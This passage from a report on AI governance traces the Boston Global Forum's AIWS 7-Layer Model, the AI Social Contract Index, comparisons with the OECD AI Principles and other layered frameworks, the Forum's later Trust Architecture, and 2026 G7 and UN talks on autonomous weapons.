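An appendix describes the policies of the G7 countries, China, Russia, India and the European Union without scoring them. Much of it is about strategy and money, such as Canada's C$125 million for research and talent or the $2 billion that the US Department of Defense planned to invest. It includes some ethical comment, for example that China's planned Social Credit System, which would score people for trustworthiness, "raises various ethical and societal questions".

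The Institute promised to publish the index on 25 April 2019, at the event where France received its brief. The agenda for that day doesn't list a publication. The "AI Government Index" in the brief may have been the result of that promise, but no country's scores seem to have appeared, then or later.

### The AI Social Contract Index

A different team at the Institute did produce a ranking of governments in 2020. That summer Nguyen brought in Marc Rotenberg, a privacy advocate who had led the Electronic Privacy Information Center in Washington, and the two launched the Center for AI and Digital Policy as part of the Institute. The Boston Global Forum's *The AI Social Contract Index, A New Report That Ranks AI Policies* (2020) announced the Center's ranking of 30 countries on 30 November. Rotenberg's *CAIDP 2020 The Year in Review* dates the full report's release to 12 December. The Forum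 called the report a "year-long assessment", but Rotenberg wrote in the preface that volunteers had put it together in a few months.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2020) covers the 25 largest economies and five other countries the researchers considered influential. They asked twelve questions about each country, including whether it had endorsed the OECD AI Principles, whether the public could take part in making AI policy, and whether people had a legal right to learn how an algorithm had reached a decision about them. A yes earned one point and a partial yes half a point, so the maximum score was 12.

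Germany came first with 10.5, followed by Canada with 9.5. The United States scored 7.5 and China 5, and Kazakhstan was last with 2.5. Germany's score was the highest available in practice, because the researchers gave no country more than half a point on three of the twelve questions. One of the three was whether a country supported the Social Contract for the Age of AI, the Forum's own 2020 document, which governments had no formal way to endorse. None of the questions was about the 7-Layer Model.

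This method is much clearer than the one proposed in 2018, and a reader can check the sums, though the scores for Poland and Turkey each differ by half a point between the grid and the ranking. Some results are strange for an index of democratic values. Saudi Arabia scored 6 and Taiwan 5.5. Saudi Arabia got a full point for endorsing the OECD principles through the G20, a group of large economies to which Taiwan does not belong. Without that point, Saudi Arabia would have scored below Taiwan. More surprisingly, Saudi Arabia also scored higher on public participation in AI policy.

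Rotenberg traces the idea for this index to *Privacy and Human Rights*, a series of international surveys that privacy advocates had started almost thirty years earlier. He does not trace it to the 2018 scheme, although that also came from the Institute and he had been on the Standards and Practice Committee. In his foreword, Dukakis calls the new index "the first methodology to evaluate and rank the AI policies of national governments" and does not mention the one he had proposed two years before.

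In the 2020 report, the Center also found that, of hundreds of ethical frameworks for AI, only the OECD principles, which the G20 had also adopted, had "significantly shaped" what national governments did. This finding reflects poorly on the Institute's earlier work.

The Center, which now describes itself as an independent non-profit, covered 50 countries in the second edition of the index. The fifth edition, the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), covered 80 and ranked Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom highest. Rotenberg (2026) presented the sixth edition, which covers 90 countries and runs to 1,739 pages, in a talk in Toronto in May, *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance*. Norway and Switzerland had joined the top tier and South Korea had left it. The United States had dropped to the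 third of five tiers, where it had also been in 2020. The Center had removed the question about the Forum's Social Contract and added a Council of Europe treaty on AI and a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics to its metrics.

### What came of the plan for 2020

The deadline for completing all seven layers was 20 February 2020, and the Standards and Practice Committee's tasks had no separate dates. Something may still have happened where the table lists "None known", since most of this work would have appeared only on the two organisations' own websites.

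| Item in the plan | Known result |
|---|---|
| AIWS Standards | A draft describing humanoid AI Citizens; no finished standards known |
| Information on threats from AI, with an index and report on their sources | None known |
| Links between companies, universities and governments | Conferences and round tables |
| Audits of how people create AI | None known |
| Report on respect for ethics codes | A partial substitute in December 2018, covering governments only |
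| AI Peace Treaty, with the United Nations | A proposal for an international accord in December 2020 |
| Declaration by AI experts against work on weapons | None known |
| AIWS court, university, healthcare, public transport and tools for political leaders | No working court, health service or transport system known; the rest is unclear |

The committee existed, at least as a published list of members. Its report on ethics codes was meant to cover governments, companies, universities and individuals, but the Michael Dukakis Institute had already narrowed the scope to governments when it restated the plan. The December 2018 report describes what governments had announced and does not assess whether they kept to any code. On the treaty, Rotenberg records that Choucri proposed an "International Accord on AI" on the Institute's behalf on 12 December 2020, nearly ten months after the deadline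 for the layers.

The Forum and the Institute created two bodies that were not in the plan, Rotenberg's Center and the AIWS Innovation Network. The network, whose leaders included Dukakis and Vint Cerf, started at Harvard on 12 December 2019, according to the Boston Global Forum's *Artificial Intelligence World Society*.

The initiative does not seem to have considered the layers finished. *The AI Social Contract Index 2020*, a page on the AIWS website dated 18 December 2020, still lists "building the 7-layer AI model" as one of its purposes.

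## The OECD AI Principles and other frameworks compared, 2019 to 2026

### The OECD AI Principles

In May 2019, a month after the Forum's second G7 conference, ministers from the OECD's member countries, most of them rich democracies, adopted their own AI principles. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) sets out five principles for "AI actors", meaning anyone who plays an active part in building, deploying or running an AI system. They should use AI to benefit people and the planet; respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values; be open about how their systems work; keep them secure and safe; and accept accountability for them. The document also recommends that governments invest in research, widen access to data and computing power, let developers test and deploy AI, prepare workers for changes in the job market, and cooperate with each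 other.

The OECD drew on a group of more than 50 experts from government, business, trade unions, civil society and universities, who met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Governments then settled the text, and 42 of them adhered to it on 22 May 2019, according to the OECD's *AI policies and initiatives*. In June the G20 leaders welcomed a set of principles drawn from it. An OECD recommendation is a political commitment, not a legally binding one, and the OECD expects the governments that adhere to do their best to carry it out. This obligation is weak, but the governments chose to accept it, and there is no sign that any government has made such a commitment to the AIWS model.

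| | AIWS 7-Layer Model (April 2018) | OECD AI Principles (2019, as revised in 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Eight individuals, published by a think tank | Governments, advised by more than 50 experts |
| Who must follow the rules | AI Citizens, with governments, companies and universities "ultimately responsible" | People and organisations that build, deploy or run AI; governments |
| Checks on AI systems | Regular audits, auditor not named | Traceable data and decisions; continuous risk management |
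| Checks on those who should comply | A planned AIWS report | A committee report to the OECD Council within five years of a revision, then at least every ten years |
| Autonomous weapons | A ban on developing them | Nothing |
| Jobs | Nothing | Training, and support for workers who lose their jobs |

The OECD's principles are not much more precise than the AIWS layers. The OECD qualifies a duty with "consistent with the state of the art" or nearly the same words four times in its five principles, and a firm could use that wording to justify doing little. But the OECD does define an AI system, as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The AIWS definition of an AI Citizen doesn't specify what counts as AI.

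The OECD principles also go further than the 2018 model on the information that people affected by a system should receive. Under the principles, a welfare claimant wrongly refused by the city's system should get plain information about the factors behind the decision, where feasible and useful, and enough information to challenge it. The 2018 model provides for neither, but its requirement of regular audits is firmer than anything in the OECD principles.

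The AIWS model and the OECD Principles differ more in the subjects they cover than in their values. The AIWS model includes a ban on autonomous weapons and a plan for AI to advise political leaders, and the OECD text has neither. The OECD is mainly an economic organisation, which probably explains why its text doesn't address weapons. The text does cover discrimination, labour rights, intellectual property, competition and small businesses, all of which Dukakis and colleagues left out. The most serious omission is discrimination, because biased decisions by AI were already a well-known problem in 2018.

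The comparison is slightly unfair to the older text, because the OECD has revised its principles twice. In November 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that it covers generative AI. In May 2024 it added provisions on misinformation, deliberate misuse and environmental sustainability. It also called for mechanisms that let people override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. Dukakis and colleagues had named "loss of control" as a danger in 2018, but they didn't propose a shutdown mechanism.

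The principles now have 47 adherents. The OECD says that the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations use its definitions of an AI system and the AI system life cycle in their laws and guidance. So the clearest legal effect of the principles has been to supply a common vocabulary. The OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence* claims that by May 2023 governments in more than 70 jurisdictions had reported over 1,000 policy initiatives that follow the principles. This count is weaker evidence of the principles' influence, because governments reported the initiatives themselves and would presumably have launched many of them anyway.

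### Layers and guidelines from other authors

Urs Gasser and Virgilio Almeida sorted AI governance into layers before the Forum did. Their 2017 model has three: technical, ethical, and social and legal. The first five AIWS layers fit into it fairly well. Layers 1 and 2 are ethical, Layer 3 is partly technical, and Layers 4 and 5 are legal. Layers 6 and 7 are areas of use and don't fit any of the three. Gasser and Almeida's model is simpler and covers only ways of governing AI.

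*Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework* (Sabbah and Uziel, 2026) uses layers for a different purpose, to make sense of the growing number of bodies that write AI rules. Sabbah and Uziel, who work on AI for Israel's National Digital Agency, adapted a description of the internet that the legal scholar Yochai Benkler published in 2000. Their infrastructure layer contains chips, data centres and the energy to run them. The logical layer contains AI models and the software that connects them. The social layer is where people and institutions use AI, for example to screen job applicants.

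Sabbah and Uziel then assign each law to the layer of the technology it governs. California's law on frontier AI developers belongs mainly to the logical layer, while the European Union's rules for high-risk uses belong mainly to the social layer. An official could use this to see that two laws with similar aims apply to different companies, or that two international bodies are duplicating each other's work. Sabbah and Uziel also point out that Google and Microsoft operate in every layer, and that no single regulator or international organisation can follow everything they do. They concede that some things, such as training data and AI agents, span several layers.

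The AIWS model could not serve this purpose, because its first five layers would all apply to either a data centre or a chatbot.

The Boston Global Forum's *7-Layer Model of AI World Society* announced the Universal Guidelines for AI, of October 2018, as the work of Marc Rotenberg, a member of the AIWS Standards and Practice Committee. The committee's main task was to write standards, but Rotenberg published the guidelines through a separate coalition. The twelve guidelines are short and much blunter than the AIWS layers. They include a ban on secret profiling and a duty to shut down a system that humans can no longer control. Rotenberg opened them to signatures from the public, including organisations, an option the 2018 model did not offer.

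### Independent reception

The OECD's "AI policies and initiatives" lists more than two dozen sets of AI guidelines but omits the AIWS model, which suggests that outsiders took little notice of it. The bar for inclusion was low, as the list includes a magazine article by the chief executive of Microsoft and a forum post on building morality into machines. The model was also early enough to be included, since several entries, including the Universal Guidelines, are from later in 2018 or from 2019. The OECD almost certainly knew of the Forum, which had given the OECD's secretary-general an award at the conference that launched the model.

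However, the OECD calls its list non-exhaustive, so the omission shows only that its staff did not consider the model essential. One incomplete list is not enough to establish how widely the model was known, and there are larger surveys, such as those by Jobin and colleagues in 2019 and Fjeld and colleagues in 2020.

Sabbah and Uziel also leave the AIWS model out of their article, though they mention other layered accounts of AI from IBM, the research firm Gartner, Gasser, and Brad Smith of Microsoft. They were comparing descriptions of the technology, so they may have known of the model and thought it irrelevant. MIT's repository holds the 2018 report, but this is not evidence of independent interest, because Choucri is a professor there.

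### The Forum's later frameworks

The Forum's circle followed the model with the Social Contract for the AI Age, dated 9 September 2020. AI World Society based it on the 18th-century idea that members of a society agree to cooperate for their common benefit. The contract is mostly about people, whereas the 2018 model began with machines. Individuals would have rights to privacy, control over their own data, and unrestricted internet use. Governments would have to make their use of AI easy to audit. The contract omits the seven layers and the ban on autonomous weapons.

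To implement the contract, AI World Society proposed a troubling system to "monitor and evaluate governments, companies, and individuals" by their contribution to norms and common values. Governments would also reward people for good work with something they could exchange for money or goods. Less than two years earlier, Dukakis and colleagues had written that China's plan to score its citizens raised ethical questions. The signatories may have intended something milder, but they did not explain who would judge individuals or how anyone could appeal.

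AI World Society also wanted a United Nations convention on AI and a specialised UN agency. The UN has since created a scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments to discuss it. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the forum's first session, in Geneva in July 2026, was the first international AI meeting to seat all 193 member states alongside companies, civil society and researchers. Both bodies are for discussion and have far less power than the agency AI World Society wanted. Sabbah and Uziel prefer a narrow role for the UN because they think it is slow and could give too much weight to undemocratic states.

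The Boston Global Forum's *Remaking the World* (2021) proposed an AI International Accord, based on the Social Contract, that would bind countries to constructive uses of AI and prohibit destructive ones.

#### AIWS Government 24/7

The AI-Government proposal of 2018 seems to have developed into AIWS Government 24/7. The name refers to round-the-clock service. The Boston Global Forum's *Boston Finance Accord* says that governments and financial systems should be able to serve citizens at any time.

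Nguyen presented the programme to Vietnam's leadership in London on 28 October 2025. The Boston Global Forum's *High-level roundtable on AI strategy with General Secretary Tô Lâm* (2025) describes it as a "human-centered model for continuous, ethical, and transparent governance". It was one of three programmes he offered to Tô Lâm, the head of Vietnam's Communist Party; the others covered digital assets and culture. In December, VietNamNet, the newspaper that Nguyen founded, reported that Tô Lâm had told the meeting Vietnam was ready to test "pioneering and disruptive ideas". The remark was friendly but did not commit Vietnam to adopting the programme. The same article lists the G7 summits of 2018 and 2019 among the milestones of AIWS, although the Forum's accounts from those years describe only conferences at Harvard and documents handed to consuls.

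#### The Trust Architecture

The Forum's most detailed framework is the Boston Global Forum's *AIWS Trust Architecture* (2026), released in March 2026. It has three layers, and they depend on each other in a way that the seven did not:

1. **Trust Standards** are eight requirements for an AI system or the institution using it, on subjects such as safety, privacy, human oversight and the reporting of incidents.
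2. **Trust Infrastructure** is the machinery for applying them, including a public dashboard of ratings, a lasting record of failures, and a "Trust Passport" that would let one country accept another's assessment.
3. **The Trusted Order** is a voluntary group of countries that would cooperate on the basis of the results.

The ratings connect the layers. An AI system would receive a score from 0 to 100, placing it in one of four tiers. Institutions and countries would have their own indexes. The Forum gives provisional weights for some of these measures. In the standard on fairness and truthfulness, for instance, factual reliability counts for 40%, fairness for 35%, and the quality and origin of the data for 25%. A developer could at least see what the assessors would look at, which was impossible with the AIWS Standards of 2018.

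The weights for countries are harder to defend. The national index is supposed to measure readiness for "trusted democratic cooperation", but public and democratic trust makes up only 15% of it. If each part were marked out of 100, a country that scored zero on that part and 90 on everything else would still get 76.5 overall. This could matter in practice, because the Forum has suggested Vietnam, a one-party state, as one of two countries for early trials. The Forum does say that the weights are illustrative and need testing. A minimum score for democratic trust would solve the problem, and the Forum already proposes a minimum for safety in critical systems.

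The Trust Architecture also lists decisions that AI may inform but never make, including criminal sentences, the withdrawal of life support, the removal of children from their families, and the use of lethal force. This is a large improvement on AI-Government, which did not specify the decisions that needed a human. On weapons, though, the Trust Architecture requires less than the 2018 model did. A government could build an autonomous weapon and still comply, as long as a person authorised each use of lethal force.

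Enforcement would be voluntary. Organisations with good ratings might get preference in public contracts, while those with serious failures could lose their status, and the failures would be recorded. A Standards Board would control the rules. The Forum would have no vote on it "as an institution", but the 17 people it proposes as members and participants include its chairman, its chief executive and two more of the 2018 model's authors. The Forum acknowledges that it cannot validate its own methods and promises to publish critical findings.

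The timetable scheduled trials of the ratings for systems in 2026, institutions in 2027 and countries in 2028. The Trusted Order would launch in 2029 only if the earlier results were satisfactory. Yet the Boston Global Forum's *The Rise of Trust in the AI Age* (2026) reports that the Forum "formally launched the AIWS Trust Order" in Tokyo on 12 June 2026, three months after publishing that plan. The event may have launched only the idea, with the working version still due in 2029. If not, the Forum skipped the validation it had called essential.

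The Boston Global Forum does not present the Trust Architecture as a revision of the 7-Layer Model. Its white paper compares the Trust Architecture with the EU's AI Act, two sets of technical guidance and a UNESCO recommendation, but not with the Forum's own earlier work or the OECD principles. When the Boston Global Forum (2026) renamed AIWS the AI Wisdom Society on 11 May, it credited four ideas and frameworks with shaping international discussion and listed nine initiatives that it would continue, but it did not include the 7-Layer Model in either list.

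### The agreement that Layer 5 called for

No G7 state is known to have signed the agreement against autonomous weapons that Dukakis and colleagues requested in 2018. The G7 did agree on guiding principles for organisations that develop advanced AI, through its Hiroshima AI Process. According to JD Supra's *AI Watch*, the OECD principles contributed to the G7's.

By the summit in Évian, France, in June 2026, the G7's most pressing concern about AI was access. The US government had recently blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most powerful models, and Euronews (2026) reported that this "loomed large" when the leaders had lunch with the heads of AI companies. They discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners" use advanced American models. They also asked officials to study how such models affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders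 vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The Boston Global Forum responded that its Trust Architecture had already addressed the questions the G7 was starting to consider. It accepted that a debate about access was narrower than its own plan, and did not mention the weapons ban.

In United Nations talks in September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called this a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Before a further conference in Geneva in November, seven countries proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Most countries supported work towards a treaty, but the conference decides by consensus, so any one country could block it.

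Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. He writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so he is not a neutral observer. At about 2 a.m. on the last day, the draft still committed countries to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

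The countries now have until 2028 to work out an instrument that may or may not be binding. Tegmark, who was on the AIWS committee in 2018, complained that they had settled for talking about the issue "for the 14th year", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). None of the seven countries behind the proposal (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) belongs to the G7, which Dukakis and colleagues had asked to lead.
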